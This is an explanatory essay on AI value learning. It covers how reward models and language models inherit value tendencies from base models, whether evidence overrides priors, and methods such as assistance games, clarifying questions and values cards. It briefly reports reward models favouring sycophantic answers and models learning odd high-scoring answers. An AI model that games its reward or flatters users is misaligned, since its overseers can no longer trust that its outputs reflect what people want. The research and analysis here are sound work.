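Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels, reading each one alongside GPT-4o's reason for it. They counted a label as correct only if both found it appropriate, and they accepted 92%. This shows that the labels were reasonable, but not that the researchers would have chosen the same labels themselves.

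Having people check a model's labels can produce different results from having people label the options themselves. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "security" and "loyalty" are equally good labels for 1,000 options, and that people working alone would use each label 500 times. If GPT-4o writes "security" 900 times, the checkers can approve every label, yet "security" will appear nearly twice as often as it would have if people had chosen the labels. Chen and colleagues report that security is prominent across the forums, but their check could not have detected such a tendency.

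Other experiments suggest that people's labels do move towards a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who labelled topics in transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked without its suggestions, and 71.5% when they saw them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a similar shift among 410 annotators on subjective tasks. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. Some of the shift may be improvement, if the model suggested good labels that people had missed. But when a question has several good answers, it is hard to say what would count as an improvement.

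Asking the checkers to explain their approval might not help. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people chose between photographs of faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made. Chen and colleagues' checkers were researchers looking for errors, and they rejected 8% of the labels, so they were probably more alert than the people in those experiments. But neither checker had written the posts. The person thinking of leaving the small town might have rejected "fulfillment" and said she was lonely.

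Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that preference data is limited by the answers offered, since people who rate answers can't select a viewpoint that none of the answers contains.

### Whether the world supplies the categories

A capable learner might arrive at human categories without being given a list of them, because the world makes some categories more useful than others. The AI researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true of values, the choice of a starting vocabulary matters much less, because a good enough learner will replace a bad vocabulary with a better one.

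Two learners can make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, which is a version of Quine's problem about translation. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one learner's variable is provably translatable into the other's.

If a learner knows the bias of a bent coin, one long run of tosses gives it no further information about another. Either run alone is also enough to work out the bias. A second learner might use an unfamiliar variable, V, that also makes the two runs independent. If V left the bias uncertain, the first run would give further information about the bias, and therefore about the second run. The runs would then not be independent given V, so anyone who knows V can work out the bias. This result holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately.

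Values may not meet these conditions. If Ana's father has an infection, his temperature and his blood test may each reveal it. Ana's sense of duty is harder to identify, because she might have written almost all of the same things out of love. Years of her letters might reveal it, but a learner rarely has two such collections that are each sufficient on their own.

The evidence that learners converge comes mostly from outside ethics. *Natural Latents* cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggesting that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. Chen and colleagues' four groups resemble Schwartz's, which is weak evidence that learners also converge on values. GPT-5.4's choices between life stories are somewhat better evidence, since they followed Americans' trade-offs quite closely when it answered immediately. But these models learned from human writing,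 so they may have just copied people's categories. Copying would be good enough for many purposes, as long as the writing came from people like those the model serves.

By contrast, Khamassi and colleagues found that the words closest to terms such as "dignity" and "fairness" in language models' numerical representations differ from the words people associate with those terms. The 64.9% agreement among Qiu and colleagues' workers suggests that people don't always apply value categories alike either, so there may be no single set for learners to converge on. Reward models favour different values depending on their base model, but this is not evidence against the hypothesis, because two learners can share the concept of loyalty and still give it different weight. None of these results tests directly whether learners with different training arrive at the same value concepts.

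*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) draws a distinction that may explain why the evidence is mixed. Some concepts, such as those of the chemical elements, seem to pick out kinds that exist whatever people's goals are, while others come and go with those goals. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and people have probably lost many concepts that hunters once used. Value concepts seem to fall at different points between these extremes. Cruelty depends partly on pain, which has similar causes and effects everywhere, so a learner might well arrive at something close to the concept of cruelty unaided. It would have much less reason to arrive at the host's idea of *veth*, and would probably have to learn it from people who live by it.

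## Whether evidence overrides the learner's starting point

Experience might still correct a learner that starts with poor labels or a poor guess about what people care about. The usual reply to worries about priors is that enough evidence makes them unimportant, because learners who start with very different priors come to agree.

Suppose two learners are considering whether Ana wants contact with her father. The first starts at odds of 10 to 1 in favour and the second at 1 to 10. They then read ten of her sentences, each twice as likely if she wants contact as if she doesn't. If the sentences are independent evidence, each one doubles the odds, so all ten multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

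| | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 10 to 1 (90.9%) | 1 to 10 (9.1%) |
| After three sentences | 80 to 1 (98.8%) | 0.8 to 1 (44.4%) |
| After ten sentences | 10,240 to 1 (99.99%) | 102.4 to 1 (99.0%) |

The first learner's odds are still a hundred times the second's, as they were before the evidence, but the difference hardly matters now that both learners are nearly certain.

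If both hypotheses predict the sentences equally well, each sentence multiplies the odds by 1, so the learners stay at 91% and 9% however many sentences they read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the general rule that if evidence can't distinguish two possibilities, someone who thought one twice as likely as the other should go on thinking so.

### What the theorems about agreement assume

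Mathematicians and philosophers have proved general versions of the reply, known as merging-of-opinions theorems. Under some conditions, two learners who share an ever-growing stream of evidence must both be certain that their opinions will converge in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worries that this certainty does not guarantee agreement and that agreement may take too long.

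According to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, differences between priors "wash out" only if the learners give probability zero to the same events. A learner with no label for the ideal reading, on which Ana wants to be someone who calls her father, in effect gives that reading a probability of zero, which stays zero even when multiplied by 1,024.

The learners must also know how the evidence relates to what they want to find out. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2008) proves that even tiny uncertainty about this can leave a large disagreement that never goes away.

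Two learners can see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because of their starting assumptions, as a simplified case with invented numbers shows. Both start at even odds on whether Ana wants contact. Both are at least 98% sure that she would write "I miss him" in 30% of her letters if she did, and in 5% if she didn't. She writes thousands of letters, and the phrase appears in 60% of them. The first learner had allowed a 1.8% chance of this rate if she wants contact and a 0.2% chance if she doesn't. The second had these two chances reversed. So the first learner becomes 90% sure that she wants contact, and the second becomes 90% sure that she doesn't. More letters at the same rate won't change either learner's conclusion.

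Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, also conclude that ideally rational people can polarize even when they share an infinite stream of evidence. The theorems rely on an assumption about how evidence relates to its subject. When the subject is values, that assumption is the planner, the model of how people choose and speak, so the theorems assume much of what a value learner needs to find out.

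### What a reward model starts with

A reward model does not apply Bayes' rule to a list of hypotheses. Developers adjust its starting language model until the scores fit people's comparisons of answers, usually on the assumption that people are noisily rational:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The comparisons directly constrain only the scores of answers that people compared. The score of any other answer depends on how the model generalises, which depends partly on what the original language model had learned. Researchers can therefore look for the influence of the starting point by asking a question that the comparisons are unlikely to have covered.

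Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Each reward model used either Llama 3, Meta's language model with about 128,000 tokens, or Gemma 2, Google's with about 256,000.

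One developer trained reward models on both Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama version to variants of "freedom". Across all ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

Some oddities in the scores did not come from the base model. The models gave low scores to the names of some groups, including "Jews" and "Black people". The researchers suggest that training against harmful answers may have caused this. If so, annotators who rejected insults may have unintentionally taught the models to give low scores to the names of the groups insulted.

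### Agency and communion

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues looked for a more systematic difference between the two families. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers the pursuit of one's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

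A further test again used ten leading public reward models, but with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in wordings such as "the greatest thing of all time" and "the most terrible thing in the world". For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, which suggests that the models were not just favouring certain words whatever the question.

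The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If both sets of rankings followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher set would exceed one from the lower set about 61% of the time. So the families overlap a good deal, and the labels "agency" and "communion" describe them only relative to each other. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

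Christian and colleagues also tested words from the five moral foundations. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

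The ten public models alone can't show that the base model caused the difference, because the models also varied in size and their developers used different data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion.

### The same difference before any comparisons

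If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already be present in the language models. Christian and colleagues checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer. They found the same pattern in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

They also compared the two families without choosing the words in advance. When developers use a reward model to train a language model, they usually penalise it for moving far from where it started. In theory, the result is:

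P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(β × score)

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The scores can be calculated from the probabilities before and after training. Christian and colleagues applied this to Gemma and Llama, although neither model was trained from the other. To turn Gemma into Llama, each word's score would have to be the log of Llama's probability for that word minus the log of Gemma's, up to a constant and a scaling factor.

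Rare tokens distort this measure. If Gemma assigns a meaningless fragment a probability of one in a billion and Llama assigns it one in a million, the log difference is 6.9, though both models would almost never produce it. If Gemma answers "freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%, the difference is only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities. In this invented example, "freedom" scores about 0.35 and the fragment about 0.000003.

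In the comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" ranked first of more than 85,000 tokens on the corrected measure, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. When the comparison was repeated for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap generally grew with model size, so it isn't limited to small models. But these comparisons all used the question about the greatest thing ever, and a model's most likely one-word answer may reflect phrases in its training text more than anything like a ranking of values.

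### Training two models on the same comparisons

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started some from Llama 3.2 3B and others from Gemma 2 2B, and used the same comparisons and settings for both. The comparisons came from Skywork, which has about 77,000, and from Unified Feedback, from which they took samples of 13,000 to 106,000. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps to track how its scores changed.

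With the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the first saved step. It narrowed over the first four saved steps, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The comparisons still moved the two models' scores closer together. In the Gemma-based model, the score for "choice" rose and the scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, the scores for "families" and "marriages" rose and those for "accuracy" and "decision" fell.

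Which dataset they used made little difference, but the amount of data mattered.

| Base models compared | Number of comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | The gap narrowed but did not close |
| Llama and Gemma | About 100,000 or more | Enough to mitigate the gap |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | The gap did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another method | More than 630,000 | A large gap remained |

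The reward model built on Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. During training on the Skywork data, its gap with the others did not narrow and may have widened.

The models in the last row came from other developers, who used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this method may also have preserved the base model's other tendencies. So that row doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few for the ordinary method.

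The controlled runs used models of only 2 or 3 billion parameters and trained a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Full training might move a model further from its starting point. The researchers measured only two kinds of value in detail, and they suggest that correcting many kinds at once might take more data.

Most of the tests also used one-word answers. The earlier token study found similar patterns in answers of up to about nine tokens, but those came from a search for high-scoring strings and don't read like advice. A model trained with the Llama-based scores might encourage Ana to take the job in Lisbon more readily than one trained with the Gemma-based scores, but the experiments don't test this.

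### When comparisons hardly bear on values

The 77,000 comparisons may have left such a simple difference in place because most of them had nothing to do with love or freedom. In the opening example, ten sentences were enough to override the starting point because they were twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found evidence of this in two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The answers annotators preferred expressed nearly the same stances as the ones they rejected, and differed mostly in length, tone and style. A model can learn from such data that people like clear answers without learning anything about what they value.

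The researchers followed four Llama and Qwen models through training and asked them 550 questions on eleven topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and found 92% agreement.

The first stage of training, in which a model imitates example answers, quickly changed how models answered. In one Llama model, it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. The examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, in which 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Examples from another dataset, Alpaca, made the same model more supportive of immigration. Neither dataset's makers had set out to teach views on the subject.

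Training on people's comparisons came next and usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which slightly understates it. On climate change, two of the three methods they tried raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and 0.27. On abortion, the increases were 0.11 or less.

The researchers then made comparisons that did bear on values. For 9,453 prompts, another language model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. For a small Llama model, the results on immigration depended heavily on the training method.

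- DPO, which trains a language model directly on the comparisons, shifted it towards support by 0.53 when the supporting answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way, because the model had started with a low probability of opposing.
- SimPO, a related method that doesn't refer back to the starting model, shifted it towards support by 0.15.
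- PPO, which uses a separate reward model and penalises departures from the starting model, hardly moved it. Support changed by 0.00 with one set of labels and by −0.02 with the other.

The penalty probably explains the PPO result, since weakening it allowed larger changes. The formula for training with a penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting language model in place of the prior. Suppose a model answers "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 20%, the penalty's weight β is 1, and the reward model scores "freedom" 1 point higher. Training multiplies the odds of "freedom" over "love" by e, or about 2.7, which raises them from 1:3 to about 2.7:3, so "love" is still slightly more likely.

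A starting point can therefore influence the result twice. The reward model inherits tendencies from its own base model, and the penalty then keeps the language model near where it began. Developers use the penalty because without it a language model can learn to produce odd answers that score well. But they also choose how strong the penalty is, so they partly set the strength of the prior.

### How honest to be about a bad cake

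Murthy, Zhao and colleagues studied a different kind of value, the balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model that psychologists had developed for polite speech. It assumes that a speaker weighs three aims: to be informative, to make the listener feel good, and to be seen as striking a certain balance between the two. The chance of each remark is:

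P(remark) ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation))

The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best remark, as β does in noisy rationality. The researchers inferred the weights from a speaker's remarks, which is inverse reinforcement learning applied to speech.

In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that an expert privately rates at one star out of five. The language model chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose indirect remarks like "not amazing".

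The researchers trained two base models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on two feedback datasets by two methods, giving eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback made both models more informative than training on HH-RLHF did, while HH-RLHF generally led them to give more weight to kindness. But the feedback did not make the two models converge. With every dataset and method, Qwen still gave more weight to information and less to presentation than Llama did.

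One exception was the number in the model that describes the balance of honesty and kindness a speaker wants to project. Under PPO, all four combinations of base model and dataset ended up with similar values for it, about 0.7. So whether training removes a difference can depend on which aspect of a trade-off one measures.

This partly confirms the result about love and freedom, using different values, a different kind of test and language models instead of reward models. Each model went through its feedback data only once, so longer training might have brought them closer. The weights are also only as reliable as the theory of polite speech they are based on. Murthy and colleagues point out that the theory's three aims come from studies of people and may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

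### Newer reward models

Later studies show that better reward models have biases too, but they do not settle whether base models still matter as much. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available. They found continuing problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with the user), as well as biases towards the styles of particular language models.

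Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested a broad set of reward models on social bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning. Models with higher scores on standard benchmarks did not consistently do better in these areas. This matters for the choice of base model, because a developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score alone may not notice which values came with it.

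Neither study repeats the test of agency and communion. The base models in that test date from 2024, and companies rarely publish the reward models they use for their products. The experiments therefore show that inheritance happens in some open models, but they are a poor guide to how large it is in current commercial ones.

### Added content, but not necessarily imposed

When two reward models learn from identical comparisons in the same way and still rank love and freedom differently, the comparisons cannot be the source of the difference. At least one model, and probably both, contains content that did not come from the comparisons. Even if the difference had disappeared completely, some of this added content might have remained, because two language models trained on much of the same text can share a prior.

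Whether this content is an imposition depends on what the annotators think, and Christian and colleagues did not ask them. If most of them would answer "love", only the Gemma-based model, not the Llama-based one, has added something they share. If they have no view about the greatest thing ever, neither model can get their view wrong. The earlier token study found some agreement between reward models' scores and votes from a website where volunteers choose between people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. However, those voters were not the people who had supplied the comparisons.

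It is also unclear whether contrary evidence would remove the difference. It remained after tens of thousands of comparisons, but few of them may have been contrary evidence. For example, an annotator's preference for a clearer explanation of how to fix a tap is not evidence against valuing freedom.

Direct evidence can quickly change a model's answers. To check their measure of differences between language models, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma fifty times over on 360 short question-and-answer pairs. The answers were words such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The copy then answered every test question about the greatest thing with one of these words, even when the wording was not in the training data. Teaching a language model to repeat a few answers is easier than changing a reward model's values. Still, the result suggests that Gemma's preference for "love" is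 not especially hard to change when the training data address it.

The PPO result on immigration comes closer to imposition, because the labels plainly favoured one stance and the model's answers did not change. If those labels had recorded the views of real annotators, developers who presented the model as reflecting those views would have attributed to the annotators a position that the annotators had rejected thousands of times.

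## Ways to detect and limit what the learner imposes

If a model can keep its answers despite thousands of contrary labels, its developers need a way to detect this and limit the damage. Six methods each remove part of what a learner would otherwise add, but each still makes an assumption that the person's evidence did not supply.

### Acting only where the readings agree

The most cautious method is for the learner to keep every interpretation that fits the evidence and take only the actions that all of them favour, so it never has to choose between them.

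Ana's sentences and calls left open whether she wants contact but puts it off, feels she owes it, or wants to be someone who calls. The table gives invented values, relative to doing nothing, for actions an assistant could take.

| Action | Delay reading | Duty reading | Ideal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a fixed time for the call | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Send her father warm messages in her name | 1 | 2 | −3 |
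| Tell her she need not call | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Every action here does harm on at least one reading, so the assistant does nothing. It can still act on smaller matters. If her father changes his number, updating it in her phone is the better choice on all three readings.

A longer list of readings leaves the learner with even fewer actions it can take. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if some set of values fits a person's behaviour, the opposite values fit it too. A learner that kept both could not update the phone number, because whatever is good on one reading is bad on its opposite. To act, it has to discard some readings that fit, and it can't work out from behaviour which ones to discard. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false if Ana's father has left a message that he is in hospital.

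An experiment in the video game Minecraft gives a rough idea of how much caution reduces an assistant's help. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built assistants that help a player build a house without seeing the plan. One assistant, which acted only when it was highly confident about what the player would do next, built 2.3% of the house and cut a simulated player's actions from 245 to 240. Another, which weighed the possible houses by their probability, built 26% and cut the player's actions to 179. The comparison is imperfect, because the cautious assistant required confidence rather than unanimity, and the researchers trained the two in different ways. Caution does suit some jobs, such as digging a foundation, which takes very little knowledge of the plan.

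### Learning by interaction

The more helpful assistant learned by playing an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same setting and share a reward function that only the person knows at first. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible reward function, updates these probabilities as it watches the person, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It therefore has a reason to find out more about the reward function before it acts.

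Suppose Ana's assistant gives the delay and duty readings a probability of one half each. Using the values in the table, booking the call is worth:

½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5

If the assistant asks first and Ana answers truthfully, it will book the call only on the delay reading:

½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5

The question is worth 1, the difference between the two, so the assistant should ask unless interrupting her would cost more than that.

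This removes the content that a learner adds by settling on an interpretation too early. But the assistant still needs a planner, a model of how people with a given goal behave. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. One that approximated noisy rationality finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The models that produced the best assistants combined planning with imitation of real players.

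Real players rated the finished assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built some walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

In this game, though, the plan of the house exists before anyone starts to build, and each block is either right or wrong. Ana may have no such plan. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume there is a true utility function to estimate. Even an assistant that is uncertain which function is Ana's assumes that she has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no such function exists. Ana's values may have been incommensurable when she was torn between Lisbon and her father and an extra €20 a month made no difference.

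Realistic computing power also limits how well an assistant can do. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which the assistant sees only what the person does. They give efficient methods that approach, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward from the best joint plan, and they prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The guarantee assumes that the person follows a suitable procedure, which real people may not do.

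### Asking in words

A language model can ask Ana what she wants. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to do this and raised its score on a measure of word overlap from 0.40 to 0.68. But the users were simulated and looked up their answers in a written profile, whereas a model would need to ask Ana because she has no such profile.

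*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) tested a model trained to ask for missing information with eight real people, on maths problems that lacked a necessary fact. They preferred this model in 52% of comparisons and a reasoning model without that training in 20%. This is good evidence that asking helps when a fact is missing. The result may not extend to values, because a missing number has a right answer and asking for it doesn't suggest what that answer should be.

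A learner that asks people about their values can still impose some of its own content, because its questions can suggest an answer. For example, "Do you call him out of love or duty?" leaves out the possibility that Ana calls because she wants to be a certain kind of daughter. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people respond to clarifying questions, GPT-5 wrote three candidate questions for each of 18 decisions, and two researchers chose the best by rating them. Participants could state preferences only on the matters these questions raised. The researchers deliberately left one decision in each scenario without a question, to compare mistakes on matters the assistant had raised with mistakes on other matters.

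People also get tired of answering questions, so *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) lets participants stop whenever they like, up to a limit of 15 questions. Each participant looks at a picture and answers questions about it, and the assistant writes a description from which another system tries to recreate the picture. The participant doesn't directly see the description. This matters little if they can compare the two pictures at the end, but Ana couldn't correct a description of her values that an assistant kept hidden.

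### Showing people the inferred value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, let people read and edit the description of their values. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want a place that is open and where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value under this definition.

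GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, about how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious questions. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 asked participants what they paid attention to when they made similar choices, then summarised their answers on a "values card", which participants could edit until they were satisfied.

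A card for Ana might be called "Staying in his life" and include "moments when he tells me something he would tell nobody else". She could cross that out and write "the relief of having done my part". A card is more precise than a label such as "honesty", which Klingefjord and colleagues show can become three different cards. One person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true.

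GPT-4 then wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants voted on whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph.

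The cards remove many misreadings that a person would spot at once, but they keep an assumption about what a value is. When a participant begins with a rule or slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 can ask what good the rule is meant to protect. This will uncover what some people care about. But others think killing is wrong whatever good it might do, and they value the rule itself. The interview pushes them to describe something else, and although they can edit what is on the card, they can't change the definition of a value behind it.

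### Using the person's own idea of a mistake

Armstrong's research agenda starts from his theorem with Mindermann. If observing behaviour isn't enough to tell values from mistakes, someone has to choose what other evidence to use. Armstrong explains his choice in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

Armstrong looks for values in the small mental models people use when they think. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film compares going with the friend and going without, and ignores almost everything else. He calls the result a partial preference. A learner would collect many of these, partly by asking short hypothetical questions, and give each one a weight. It would adjust the weights according to the person's preferences about their own preferences, then combine everything into a utility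 function.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that on Sunday evenings Ana prefers watching television to calling her father, with a weight of 4, and prefers talking to him over not talking to him, with a weight of 3. She also wishes that laziness influenced her life less, and this wish halves the first weight to 2. The call now outweighs television by 3 to 2. The learner didn't need its own theory of procrastination to treat watching television as a mistake, because it used Ana's own wish, and television would still outweigh the call for someone without that wish.

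The learner still has to assume that values are found in these mental models, which Armstrong acknowledges is a normative assumption. It also needs default rules for combining preferences when the person has no view on how to combine them. A commenter on the agenda adds that the learner has to identify whose preferences it has found. When Ana pictures her father waiting by the phone, her mind contains a model of a man who wants a call, but nothing in her brain labels that wish as his rather than hers.

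Armstrong thinks preferences that conflict, change or can be influenced are relatively easy to deal with. He worries more about preferences that people haven't formed yet. If an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, people may have views about tyranny and about accepting election results, but no view about a case that combines them. If a learner attributes such a view to them, it has added that view itself. Armstrong therefore recommends avoiding futures in which people's moral categories break down.

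*Full toy model for preference learning* applies his procedure to one simple agent with contradictory preferences. This tests the steps but gives no evidence about people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) offers some indirect support for using a person's own standards. It finds that an assistant can use a population to learn which preferences commonly vary, such as how much detail people want, but not exactly what each user wants. Similarly, a learner could discover from a population that people differ about missed calls, but it would still have to find out what Ana thinks of hers.

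### Comparing learners with different starting points

Developers can't remove a learner's starting point, but they can vary it by training several learners from different base models on the same evidence. If the learners reach different conclusions, that is a sign of added content, as it was when reward models differed over "love" and "freedom".

Training also involves chance, such as the order in which a learner sees its examples, so a developer should train a few copies from each base model. If copies from the same base model differ from each other as much as they differ from copies trained from other base models, the base model may not be the cause of the differences.

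A disagreement between learners shows which conclusions to check, but not which learner is wrong. If one learner concludes that Ana calls out of duty and another that she calls out of affection, she might agree with one, both or neither, so there is good reason to ask her.

Agreement proves less, because learners can share an error. Suppose the delay and duty readings start out equally likely, and each of two learners picks the right one 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and both pick duty, the odds that they are right are:

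(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81

If the second learner copies the first, the odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, the same as for one learner. Two language models trained on much of the same text will usually fall between copying and independence.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight models of Minecraft players and tested it with the others. In most cases the assistants still helped. This is reassuring, but six of the eight models had learned from the same 18 recorded sessions, played by only five people. If those five shared an unusual habit, all six models could have picked it up.

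Averages can hide errors too. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures will still predict the overall figure of 50% exactly. Learners that agree about a whole population may also disagree about Ana, so developers need to compare them case by case.

### When a correction settles the matter

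Several of these methods depend on the person's answer, which raises the question of how much that answer should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play.

- Extension: annotators apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Designers who disagree with an annotator can simply overrule them.
- Evidence: annotators' judgements are evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is accurate or what a community finds offensive. Designers should take them into account, but other evidence may outweigh them.
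- Authority: annotators have the standing to decide, for example because they represent the public. Designers then have a reason to comply even if they think the decision is mistaken.

The same distinction helps when someone corrects an account of their own values. Suppose Ana reads in a learner's account that she calls her father out of duty, and she replies that she misses him. If her role is only to help apply the developer's definition of "duty", her answer stands in for the developer's judgement. The developer can tell her that she has misunderstood the definition, but that would not show what she values.

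If the question is why she called in March, her answer is evidence, and probably better evidence than anyone else has, but she may misremember or deceive herself. Similarly, the man who denied wanting to leave his job may have believed what he said.

Ana has authority over whether the assistant books the next call, because it is her Sunday and her father. She doesn't need to prove that she understands herself to have that authority. She may also have it where her values are unsettled. If she has never decided whether the calls are mainly for him or for her, she may be deciding as she answers rather than reporting something that was already true.

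So her correction can settle what the assistant should do even if it doesn't explain her past behavior. The assistant could book the calls and remain unsure why she missed the earlier ones. But she can't decide for her father that he wants to hear from her.

Coyne argues that extension and authority can't be combined, because people have no independent authority if the designers can overrule them for disagreeing. When OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, it tended to reject those who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This screening made sense because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But an assistant that promised Ana the final say, then ignored any answer that didn't fit its existing model of her, would mislead her about her role.

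### Whether asking only postpones the problem

A more basic objection is that every answer is more text to interpret. Ana's "I miss him" needs interpreting when she says it to an assistant, just as it did in her letter. If the assistant asks whether she means it, her "yes" may be sincere, polite, or an attempt to end the conversation, and asking about that would only produce another answer to interpret. Eventually the learner has to rely on its own assumption about what she means, so asking seems only to delay when it adds content of its own.

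Some assumption remains, and it affects a question's value. The earlier calculation gave the assistant's question a value of 1 by assuming that Ana answers truthfully. Suppose instead that on the duty reading she would still say she wants to talk to her father 60% of the time, because daughters are expected to say that. A "yes" then raises the probability of the delay reading only from 50% to 62.5%, and the question's value falls to 0.4. If she would always say it on the duty reading, the value is 0.

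But an answer can be useful without being certain, and different kinds of evidence can mislead for different reasons. Politeness might explain why Ana says she misses her father, but it is less likely to explain why she moved a dinner to be free when he called. The objection is most serious when a single assumption affects how the assistant interprets all the evidence. If it treats everything Ana says or does about her family as convention, even a hundred answers won't change its conclusion.

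One reply is that people manage without a final interpretation too. Friends misunderstand each other, notice, and correct the mistake. On this view, an interpretation doesn't have to be certain as long as the person can correct it. This standard is sensible and matches the third condition on imposition, that content is imposed only if contrary evidence does not remove it.

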